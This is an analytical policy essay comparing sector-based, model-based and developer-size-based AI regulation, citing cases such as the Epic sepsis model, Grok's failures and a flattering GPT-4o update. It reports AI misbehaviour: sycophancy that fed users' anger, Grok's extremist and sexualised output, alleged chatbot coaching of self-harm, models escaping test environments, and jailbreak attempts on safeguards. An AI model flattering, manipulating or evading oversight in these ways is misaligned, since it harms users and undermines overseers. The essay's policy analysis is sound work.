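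The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it isn't binding. Supervisors will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance is also about financial consequences, so a family wrongly refused a mortgage has to rely on other law, such as the rules against discrimination in lending.

A footnote in the regulators' guidance on model risk excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are supposed to choose suitable controls through their ordinary risk management. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that this leaves bankers to solve many of the problems themselves. The regulators plan to ask for information about these systems, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management*.

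The exclusion makes the guidance depend on technique again. If a bank replaced a statistical credit score with a generative model, the new system would fall outside the guidance even though it made the same lending decisions. Generative models are harder to test, but the supervisors could have asked for different tests and kept the guidance's other principles, such as judging a model by its use.

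### The operational design domain

Vehicle regulators describe the setting for a product more precisely than either the FDA or the banking supervisors. An automated driving system has an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which its maker designed it to work. These conditions can include types of road, places, speeds, weather and time of day. The term comes from a standard by SAE International, an engineering body.

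In June 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles allowed Mercedes-Benz to offer Drive Pilot, which takes over the driving in slow highway traffic. The permit limited it to named highways, daylight and speeds of up to 40 miles an hour, and excluded construction zones, heavy rain, heavy fog and flooded roads. A United Nations regulation similarly allows automated lane-keeping only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

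A car can check many of the conditions under which its driving system is permitted to operate. It can compare its position with a map, measure its speed and prevent the system from starting outside those conditions. Medical software has no comparable way to confirm that the person reading its advice is a doctor with time to think. Some driving limits are still vague, because deciding when rain is heavy takes judgment.

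Defining a system's operating domain does little if drivers can ignore it. Tesla's Autosteer, part of its Autopilot driver-assistance system, was meant for attentive drivers on controlled-access highways, but drivers could also switch it on elsewhere. In 2017, after a fatal crash in Florida, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023, after the US road-safety regulator found that Autosteer's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse.

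The recall was a software update that added more prominent warnings and extra checks for drivers using Autosteer away from controlled-access highways, but did not block the feature there. Four months later the regulator began investigating whether the update was adequate, partly because updated cars had continued to crash. Unlike California, the federal government does not approve automated systems before sale, so it had to rely on a recall.

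### What the three regimes have in common

All three regimes regulate products in their setting, with stricter requirements where errors are more serious. Each also places the main duties on a company the regulator already knows.

| | Medicine | Banking | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| What determines scrutiny | Intended use, and whether a clinician can check the advice | Size and purpose of the decisions | Roads, speeds and weather |
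| Who has to act | Device maker | Bank | Vehicle maker |
| What a change requires | A new submission if the change is significant and outside the agreed plan | Further analysis if the bank extends the model to a new use | In California, approval for a wider domain |

Each regime also expects someone to reassess a system's risks when circumstances change. A bank should do this when it moves a model from staffing to mortgages, and a carmaker should do it before letting its system drive at night. Reassessment works less well when the part that changes belongs to a company outside the sector.

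### One language model in a hospital and a bank

Suppose a hospital buys a product that ranks emergency patients, and a bank builds a tool that summarises loan applications, both using the same language model. The model's developer releases a new version that occasionally drops the word "no" when it summarises a long document. At the hospital, "no chest pain" becomes "chest pain", and a patient moves ahead of someone who is sicker. At the bank, "no missed payments" becomes "missed payments", and the bank refuses a loan to a reliable borrower.

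The FDA could make the device maker correct or withdraw its product, and banking supervisors could press the bank to improve its controls. But each regulator would see only the errors in its own sector, and might mistake them for a local fault. The FDA normally couldn't use its device powers to order the developer to retrain a general-purpose model. Banking supervisors can examine some companies that provide services to banks, but that wouldn't help the hospital.

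Defenders of sector regulation can reply that buyers don't need to see inside a model to use it safely. For the products its guidance covers, the Federal Reserve accepts that suppliers may withhold code and data, but still expects banks to validate what they buy and compare the products' outputs with real outcomes. Hall Render advises companies that build on outside models to negotiate fixed versions, notice of updates, audit rights and help after incidents. A hospital with such a contract could keep the old version until it had tested the new one.

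University of Michigan researchers showed with a widely used sepsis-warning model that testing on site can find faults a supplier has missed or not disclosed. Buyers can also repeat a test automatically. In 2024, Innolitics asked the FDA whether running the same test every night would be enough to detect an unannounced change to a model. A product's design can also limit what a faulty model can do, as UpDoc's separate dosing algorithm shows.

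The evidence for contracts is much weaker. Hall Render's list is legal advice and does not show how often developers agree to such terms or whether the terms have prevented any harm. A large bank may be able to insist on them, but a small hospital probably can't. Locking in one version also means the buyer goes without improvements and keeps any faults in that version.

Local tests can easily miss rare faults. If the model drops a "no" in one of every 500 documents, a hospital that checks 200 has about a 67% chance of seeing no errors. If 30 buyers each checked 200 and pooled the results, they could expect to find about 12 errors. Neither the FDA's device rules nor the banking guidance requires hospitals and banks to share test results with each other.

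Even a buyer that finds the fault can only work around it, for example by adding a second check or changing supplier. Only the developer can correct the weights for everyone. In the Tesla case, the regulator had authority over the one company that could update two million cars. The EU's AI Office has comparable authority over the developers of general-purpose models, but the FDA and the banking supervisors do not. If the FDA got the hospital's product withdrawn, the bank could keep using the same faulty model.

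## Rules triggered by the size of the developer

A law can also apply to a company because of its size, regardless of which models it builds or how its customers use them. In their July 2025 paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that this is the best way to handle the new kinds of risk from the most advanced AI. In their view, rules for uses come too late for a flaw that enters a model in training, and rules for models depend on technical definitions that soon go out of date, while the group of companies at the frontier changes more slowly.

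### The case for regulating companies

The paper's sample statute would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. Only work on models meant for a wide range of intellectual tasks counts, so a carmaker that spent $2 billion on self-driving software would probably be exempt. The $1 billion figure is an illustration, and legislators could choose to count only spending on computation. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American companies are building frontier systems.

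Supporters' main reason for these rules is that much of the danger lies in how a company works. Suppose a developer deliberately keeps dangerous biology out of a highly capable agent's training data but trains a much weaker model on it. Each might pass its own safety test, but someone inside the company could connect them. A developer could also use an unreleased model to trade on financial markets, and the risk would then depend on the developer's staff and other software as well as on the model.

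In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht agrees that product rules miss models a developer uses only internally. He adds that some harms build up across many products, as may have happened with smartphones and teenagers' mental health. The smartphone example is a weaker argument for regulating companies, because no single phone maker or social network caused the effect either.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. American law sets many requirements according to the size of the bank, because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight. The law examines each drug individually, because a manufacturer's later actions rarely make a drug riskier once it has left the factory. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users is more like the bank's product, since attackers keep finding new ways to manipulate it.

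Regulating the company also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. If a developer changes its chatbot 50 times in a year by adjusting weights, adding tools or combining models, a law that requires a safety report for each new model has to specify which changes count. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have the company report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found, and sooner if it is about to take an especially risky step. A trigger based on size also gives developers no reason to avoid looking for dangerous capabilities, whereas a trigger based on those capabilities might.

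They would keep rules for models and uses, but in a smaller role. Their proposal leaves out narrow systems, such as software for processing insurance claims, and they accept that some uses may need rules of their own. They also consider it a sensible intermediate step for a law to use a very large model as the trigger and then regulate the whole company.

In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) prefer to keep training compute as the trigger, combined with other measures. They argue that the special challenges of foundation models come from the models themselves, "not their creators (who vary considerably)". To protect small firms, they suggest exemptions or lighter duties, and three states have since done something close to this.

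### Revenue tests in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 uses a compute threshold to decide which developers it covers and a revenue test to decide how much they must do. A covered developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that most of the law's requirements apply only to companies that exceed both thresholds.

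Several of the extra duties concern the company's internal activities. According to the text in AGORA, a large developer's published risk plan must cover how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages risks from using its own models internally. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those internal risks, normally every three months. Smaller frontier developers have neither duty.

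Legislators first set the revenue test at $100 million to avoid overburdening start-ups. They later raised it to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, and dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030, according to a California Assembly analysis.

New York's original law covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on computation for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, replaces this spending test with California's revenue test. Davis Polk's *New York Joins California* notes that an office within the state's financial regulator will administer the law.

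Illinois adopted the same $500 million revenue test in July 2026. It was also the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audits start in 2028. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). For a company just above the revenue threshold, $3 million is about 0.6% of a year's revenue, and for the leading developers the share is far smaller.

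A developer can be large by research spending but not by revenue. Suppose a new company raises $3 billion from investors and spends $2 billion of it developing a frontier model before it has any revenue. It would not count as large in any of the three states, but the Carnegie paper's test would cover it from the year it planned the spending. Revenue is a reasonable guide to which companies can afford compliance lawyers, but research spending is a better guide to which are working at the frontier.

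Counting affiliates' revenue might close part of this gap. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* suggests that affiliates could include major investors. California's definition depends on control, though it gives no percentage. A start-up with $40 million in revenue would count as large if a company with $3 billion in revenue controlled it, but probably not if that company owned a tenth of the shares and had no power over the start-up's decisions.

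California could still change the test. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie report on implementing SB 53, lists which companies to cover among the state's choices. The Department of Technology must consider in its yearly recommendations whether the definition of a large developer identifies "well-resourced" ones. A test that counted investors' money as well as sales would identify them better.

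### The White House accord

The federal government has also asked companies, rather than models, to meet safety commitments, but without making them law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should have:

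- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The controls should also stop models from hacking into other systems in unintended ways. By then Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models got out of their test environments.

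The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the White House published deadlines it had agreed with the companies, listing SpaceX in place of xAI. Stan reports the dates.

| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
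| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

All of this is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

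The deadlines are also easy to meet without achieving much. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could comply by signing a contract on 30 December, before the auditor had examined a single model. Still, these auditors could start a year before Illinois requires any, and their task is broader. They are supposed to assess whether a company's controls work, while the Illinois audits check compliance with the state's law. However, Illinois can fine a company that refuses an audit.

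The accord is the simplest form of company-based regulation, a list of names. Nobody has to measure compute or revenue to know that it covers Meta. But a new company that catches up will be added only if it volunteers. Signatories can also leave, although the accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

### Hard cases

The table applies the two main versions of the size trigger to companies that might be difficult cases. The state test requires both a model above the compute threshold and more than $500 million in revenue. The spending test is the $1 billion test from the Carnegie paper.

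| Case | State test for large developers | Spending test |
|---|---|---|
| A small firm builds a dangerous model cheaply | Not covered | Not covered |
| A foreign developer releases a model's weights | Covered if it meets both conditions | Covered if it spends enough |
| A retailer with $50 billion in revenue trains only small forecasting models | Not covered | Not covered |
| A technology giant spends $1.5 billion on general-purpose models that lag far behind the best | Covered only if a model exceeds the compute threshold | Covered |
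| A large bank uses a small developer's model | Neither is covered | Neither is covered |

The most serious problem with these rules is that they could miss a small firm that trains a capable model. If training methods improve as fast as Epoch AI's best guess, matching a model that cost $70 million to train would cost about $700,000 two years later, which a company with ten employees could afford.

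Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that a rule for the largest companies may not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread widely, and that they have no very good answer for the rest. They suggest a separate set of company rules if there are still few risky developers, and heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. California's legislators similarly found in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need a new law.

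Supporters of size-based rules reply that the largest developers will still create distinctive risks, which someone has to investigate. This is convincing if dangerous skills appear at large companies first. Regulators could then learn about a skill before small firms could copy it, but they would not have long, because open models catch up quickly.

These rules can be hard to enforce against foreign developers. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the three state laws reach any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. But a developer with no American offices may ignore a fine, and officials may be unable to check its revenue. They cannot simply turn to the American company that hosts the weights, because companies that only host, license or use other developers' models are not frontier developers,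 as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. A compute threshold would not help, because the developer would still be abroad. A rule for hosts or deployers could at least be enforced against those in the United States.

The retailer is a minor problem, because both versions of the trigger consider what kind of AI a company builds as well as how much money it has. The technology giant with mediocre models is a harder case. Under the spending test, it would have to follow the same rules as the leaders even if its models could do nothing dangerous. Defenders can reply that a company spending $1.5 billion a year can afford regular disclosures and may catch up quickly. That reply works well if the law requires reports and audits, but not if it requires permission for each release.

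In the last case, suppose the bank has $50 billion in revenue and its supplier has $100 million. Neither has to publish a risk plan, because the bank didn't train the model and the supplier is too small, even if its model exceeds the compute threshold. Yet the model could affect millions of borrowers through this one customer. Ball and Ramakrishnan would leave such lending decisions mostly to other rules, and a lending rule would suit those decisions better. But it would not address a flaw in the supplier's security, and stolen weights would be just as useful to a thief regardless of the supplier's revenue.

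A large developer might also try to look small by dividing its research among subsidiaries. If three subsidiaries split $1.2 billion of research equally, each would spend only $400 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that such a split would be obvious with so few companies at the frontier, and that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one. The states' rule on affiliates does the same.

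### Applying the four tests

Company size does best on timing because a developer can know before a training run whether the law covers it, and the developer's duties continue between releases. Revenue tests can lag, however, because they use the previous year's revenue. A company whose revenue rose from $300 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 would not count as large until 2028. Including planned spending in the test, as the Carnegie paper does, avoids that delay.

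Revenue is also easy to check. Listed companies publish it, and a regulator can ask private ones for their accounts. Spending on a particular kind of AI research is harder to verify, because engineers may divide their time between a chatbot and an advertising system. A company that spent $1.1 billion on such research could get below the threshold by reclassifying $150 million of it.

A trigger based on developer size should age better than a compute threshold because, as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, legislators find it easier to follow which companies lead the industry than how engineers train models. A fixed dollar threshold still needs revising, though. A start-up whose revenue tripled every year would go from $50 million to $500 million in just over two years, even if its models stayed equally far behind the best.

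Developer size is the worst trigger for tracking risk, because a small company can build a dangerous model and a large one can build harmless ones. Size is still a sensible basis for requiring a board committee or regular reports on internal use, which take staff and money, but it is a poor basis for deciding whose model weights need protection from theft. A law could limit duties that take staff and money to large companies and still let the regulator examine any developer's model that did unusually well on a hacking test.

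## What predicts harm when one model serves many deployers

The four deployers in the earlier example run the same weights, so any difference in the harm they cause must come from something else, such as their instructions, tools, users or staff. Researchers have only partly established how much these factors matter compared with a change of model.

### The ideal experiment

An ideal experiment would run several models in several settings and measure the harm in each combination. For example, two hospitals could each use two models to sort emergency patients, assign the models at random, and count serious errors per 1,000 patients.

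| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 30 |
| Model B | 5 | 15 |

Switching from model A to model B halves the errors at both hospitals. Moving either model from Hospital 1 to Hospital 2 triples its errors. Both matter here, but the hospital matters more than the model. If model B had made 60 errors per 1,000 patients at Hospital 2 instead of 15, which model was safer would depend on the hospital.

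Each existing study fills in only part of such a table. Serious harms are often rare, so researchers would need very large samples to count them. They also can't ethically expose people to a product they expect to hurt them, and the companies hold most of the records. Researchers therefore usually measure a stand-in for harm, such as accuracy, or look at what happened after a company changed one part of a product.

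### One sepsis model in four health systems

The best evidence on a single model in different settings comes from hospitals. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and many American hospitals use software to warn staff of it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a model that scored each patient's risk from 0 to 100. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the model's weights were fixed, so every hospital ran the same model.

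University of Michigan researchers reported in 2021 that the model did poorly at their hospital, and researchers elsewhere got very different results. The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so a perfect model gets 1 and a coin toss gets 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that accuracy in these early studies ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. Some of that spread may come from researchers defining sepsis differently.

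In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) applied one definition of sepsis to 227,091 visits at four health systems. The original model's accuracy still ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The weights were the same everywhere, so the gap must come from differences in the patients, the records or the way each hospital worked.

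The model mattered too. Epic released a second version in 2022, and Wong and colleagues compared both versions on the same visits and found the new one more accurate at every site. The lowest of the four scores rose from 0.65 to 0.82, an improvement almost as large as the gap between the best and worst sites under the old version. But several things had changed at once, including the statistical method and the fact that each health system now tuned the model on its own past patients before switching it on, so the study can't show how much each change helped.

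Even after local tuning, the new version performed differently at each site.

| Second version of the Epic model | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (1 is perfect) | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged visits that involved sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Copying another hospital's alert threshold could be a serious mistake. Michigan had to set its threshold at 14 to catch 60% of cases, so Emory's threshold of 37 would have missed more of them. Michigan's staff would also have had about seven false alarms for each real case, against about three in Oregon. With that many false alarms, nurses may start to ignore the alerts.

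Some of these differences lie outside a hospital's control. The typical visit to MetroHealth lasted about five hours, and sepsis patients are probably easier to distinguish from people who go home the same day than from other very ill patients. The study also measured accuracy rather than deaths or delayed treatment, and the Epic model performs only one task. Still, the study shows that a supplier's single accuracy figure is a poor predictor of accuracy at a particular hospital. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the model's original version.

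### Two products from one Claude model

In June 2026 Anthropic sold one general-purpose model as two products, which share weights but differ in their safeguards and in who can use them. It described Claude Mythos 5 as "the same underlying model" as Claude Fable 5, with some safeguards removed, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported the same.

Fable's safeguards are separate AI systems that look for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's skills by distillation. When they detect one, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic reported that this switch never happened in more than 95% of Fable sessions, and that Fable's performance in those sessions was effectively the same as Mythos's. Mythos went to the selected security specialists and infrastructure companies that already had Mythos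 Preview. Anthropic also planned a third arrangement for some biology researchers, with the biology safeguards off and the hacking safeguards on.

Anthropic called Mythos the strongest model in the world at cybersecurity, but in the company's tests, Fable's safeguards stopped it from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks. A capability evaluation of the weights would give the same result for both products, although a criminal with a Fable subscription would get much less help than one who had somehow obtained Mythos.

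Those tests did not include attempts to get round the safeguards. Anthropic invited outsiders to try, and they found no universal jailbreak (a method that defeats the safeguards on almost any request) in more than 1,000 hours of testing. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short first trial. The safeguards also protect only the product, so a thief who copied Fable's weights would have Mythos.

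Anthropic changed both the safeguards and the customers between the two products, so either could explain a difference in harm. If Mythos users never attack anyone, that may be because Anthropic chose them carefully. The comparison does show that safeguards can greatly change what an ordinary customer can do with a model, but not how many attacks they prevent.

The export controls that briefly took both products off the market in June treated them alike. That made sense if officials were worried about the weights, but less sense if they were worried about what a foreign customer could do with Fable.

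### Grok's instructions, features and platform

Two failures of the chatbot Grok help separate the parts of a deployment. Its developer, xAI, also owned the social network X, where Grok replied to users' posts from a public account.

On 7 July 2025 xAI updated the software around Grok and accidentally brought back some old instructions. The account then posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler, sometimes without prompting. The update was live for 16 hours. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI experimented with the instructions and traced the behaviour to a few lines that told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to keep its replies engaging. In a thread full of extremist posts, Grok therefore wrote more extremist posts.

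*Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (KOST 103.5, 2025) quotes the company as saying the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". Its owner, Elon Musk, was less sure, writing in a post reproduced by Maginative (2025) that he had spent hours on Grok's instructions but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Both may be right, since the instructions could have set off behaviour that Grok's training had made likely. Testing this would require giving the same instructions to other companies' models.

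The failure that winter involved a feature that X launched on 29 December. It let users alter photographs of real people by asking Grok, and many used it to undress women and children, The Independent reported. An xAI image generator called Aurora produced the pictures, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. Two days after the launch, Musk shared an image of himself in a bikini.

*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before. The article estimates that at least 41% were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a broader definition and put the sexualised share at 65%. Its random sample of 20,000 images included 101 sexualised images of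 children, which implies more than 23,000 in total.

The feature was new and free, and the network's owner had just advertised it, which probably explains the 14-fold rise better than a sudden change in the model would. Images became much rarer after 8 January, when X restricted the feature to paying users. X later blocked requests to its Grok account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that neither restriction applied to Grok's own app or website, where people could still make sexual images in private. Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that the app did not require a subscription.

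The platform made the harm worse in a way that no test of the image generator would have revealed. Grok published the altered pictures as replies on X, so a woman's followers could see them before she did. Tools for making such images already existed, but users had to seek them out.

The model itself may still contribute to the harm. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) attributes the problem to weak safeguards around image generation. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites accusations that xAI trained Grok on images of child abuse. If they are true, part of the problem is in the weights. Vergnolle also says Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025.

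The EU's Digital Services Act requires X to assess such risks every year, but none of X's three reports mentioned Grok. Vergnolle found three variants of Grok and argues that X should have included them because each was either part of X or closely related to it. A company that can choose which parts of its service to assess can leave out the part that causes harm.

### Lawsuits over chatbots and minors

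On 14 October 2026 Iowa, Arizona and six other states sued OpenAI under their consumer-protection laws. The states allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to harm themselves or others, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from telling parents or friends what they had told the chatbot. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children and will keep improving them. Florida had sued in June, and its claims include negligence and strict liability, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

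These are allegations, and they combine causes that an experiment would separate. A chatbot might hurt a teenager because its training made it too agreeable, because it remembers past conversations, or because nobody checked the user's age. The plaintiffs don't have to show which of these mattered most, because OpenAI was responsible for all of them.

Comparing companies gives a little more information. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) reports that Kentucky sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for creating custom chatbots, in January 2026, alleging that the company preyed on children and led them to self-harm. If similar harms occur with different companies' chatbots, long personal conversations with minors may be dangerous with many models. But companies also train their models in similar ways, so their chatbots may have the same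 faults.

OpenAI may have created a better test in August 2026, when it released a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations. If the underlying model stayed the same, the company could compare how often conversations went badly before and after the change, but outsiders would need its records to do so. Fortune reports that Common Sense Media, a group that reviews products for children, found some of the protections did not work as intended. The states say it is far from clear that the current version is any less dangerous.

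### Persuasion experiments with 19 models

Experiments on political persuasion come closest to holding the setting fixed while changing the model. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a set of statements before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

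They varied the size of the model, its post-training, its instructions and what it knew about the participant.

| Change | Added persuasion (percentage points) | Who could make the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much training compute | 1.6 | Developer |
| A newer version of GPT-4o with different post-training | 3.5 | Developer |
| Choosing the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 | Developer or deployer |
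| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | Developer or deployer |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 | Developer or deployer |
| A conversation instead of a written message (GPT-4o) | 2.9 | Developer or deployer |

Post-training mattered more than any plausible increase in size. The August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points, though researchers believe they used about the same amount of training compute. At 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in compute, a developer would need about 160 times as much to get the same gain. A rule based on a compute threshold would treat the two versions the same.

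The figure for compute is less certain for commercial products. Persuasion rose steadily with compute among open models that the researchers had post-trained in the same way. They found no reliable link among models that companies had post-trained by their own methods, which are the models most deployers buy.

Choosing among draft replies also raised the persuasive effect of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, matching the older GPT-4o, which used roughly 50 times the training compute. Hackenburg and colleagues class this method as post-training, but a separate model picks the best draft during the conversation, and the weights of the model that writes the drafts stay the same. A deployer could therefore add it without retraining the underlying model, though it would need more inference compute. Persuasion hardly rose when the researchers did change the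 weights by fine-tuning open models on 9,000 successful conversations.

The instructions mattered about as much. A model told to supply facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some popular techniques, including appeals to the participant's moral values, were less persuasive than that basic instruction. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

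Persuasion is not always harmful, since a chatbot might persuade someone to see a doctor. The participants were paid, and people who come across a political chatbot elsewhere may close the window. Even so, the experiments are strong evidence on what makes a model persuasive, because the researchers assigned the instructions at random and could compare models on the same task. Rules against political manipulation that covered only the largest models would miss much of what makes a chatbot persuasive.

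### A flattering update to GPT-4o

A month after that newer GPT-4o, OpenAI updated the model again and introduced a fault that its tests missed. The update, released over 24 and 25 April 2025, made ChatGPT flatter its users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI combines several reward signals in GPT-4o's reinforcement learning, and for this update it added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. This did not require a change to the model's basic design or its pre-training.

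OpenAI's automatic tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Asking users what they like will not catch a model that has learned to please them. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

On the Sunday after the release, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt, which reduced much of the problem, and the next day it began restoring the previous version of the model. New instructions could therefore partly hide a fault from training without removing it. In the July 2025 Grok case, xAI blamed the instructions, while its owner partly blamed the training. A deployer that sees bad behaviour often can't tell whether the instructions or the training caused it.

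The GPT-4o update is good evidence that post-training can make a chatbot worse for its users within days, but weaker evidence of how much harm results. OpenAI described the behaviour and withdrew the update, but did not report how many people acted on the bad advice. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the flattery worse, so the same weights might have been less harmful in a product without memory.

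### Errors that models share

A fault in a model's weights reaches every deployer that uses them. Checking one company's model with another's protects a deployer well only if the two make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether they do.

They used two public collections of test results, covering 349 and 71 models, and looked at questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly. In the smaller collection, the pair gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so models choosing among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. In the larger collection, the models agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% expected by chance.

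Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. In the larger collection, a shared architecture added about 8 percentage points to the rate of agreement and a shared company about 7. This is some of the only direct evidence that architecture matters to deployers, but it is hard to interpret because models with the same architecture often descend from the same base model or learn from similar data. The finding is also about whether models make the same errors, not whether they make more errors.

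More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. A recruiter that switched to a more accurate model might therefore make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them would match its competitors' mistakes.

Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market with real CVs and job descriptions. In one version, 20 employers each picked a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers' choices had been unrelated, the figure would have been:

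0.75^20 ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%

If all 20 employers had used a single model in the same way, they would all have chosen the same quarter of applicants, and the other 75% would have got no interview.

Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable. The results also changed when each employer had one job to fill and could move on to other candidates. In that case, a single shared model gave the applicants who found work better access to their preferred employers, but made employers less likely to hire the best people. Shared errors therefore don't hurt everyone, but applying to more companies helps an applicant whom the models wrongly mark down much less than it should, and an audit of one recruiter wouldn't reveal the problem.

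### What incident counts leave out

Databases of AI incidents usually lack some of the details needed to compare models and uses. The AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on news reports, usually names the alleged developer, the alleged deployer and the people harmed. The OECD's incident monitor also relies on news. Reporters can often describe what a product was for, but they rarely know which version of a model it ran, what its instructions were or which tools it could use.

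Developer and deployer are also the same company in many of the best-known cases. OpenAI trains its models and runs ChatGPT, and xAI did the same with Grok. An entry for either product is weak evidence of what the same model would do if a hospital deployed it. If a small recruiter's tool fails, journalists may name the recruiter but not the company that trained the model.

The number of reports depends on three things:

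reported incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms reported

Suppose chatbot A has a billion conversations a year and causes one serious harm per million, while chatbot B has 50 million conversations and causes ten per million. If journalists report a tenth of the harms from each, a database of those reports will contain 100 incidents for A and 50 for B. Chatbot A will look twice as bad, although a conversation with B is ten times as likely to cause serious harm.

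Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026) unofficially counts about 80 injury and state lawsuits against OpenAI in the United States. The states say that ChatGPT has nearly half of the American market, so it would attract many lawsuits even if it were no more dangerous than its rivals. Lawyers also have a reason to sue the company with the most money.

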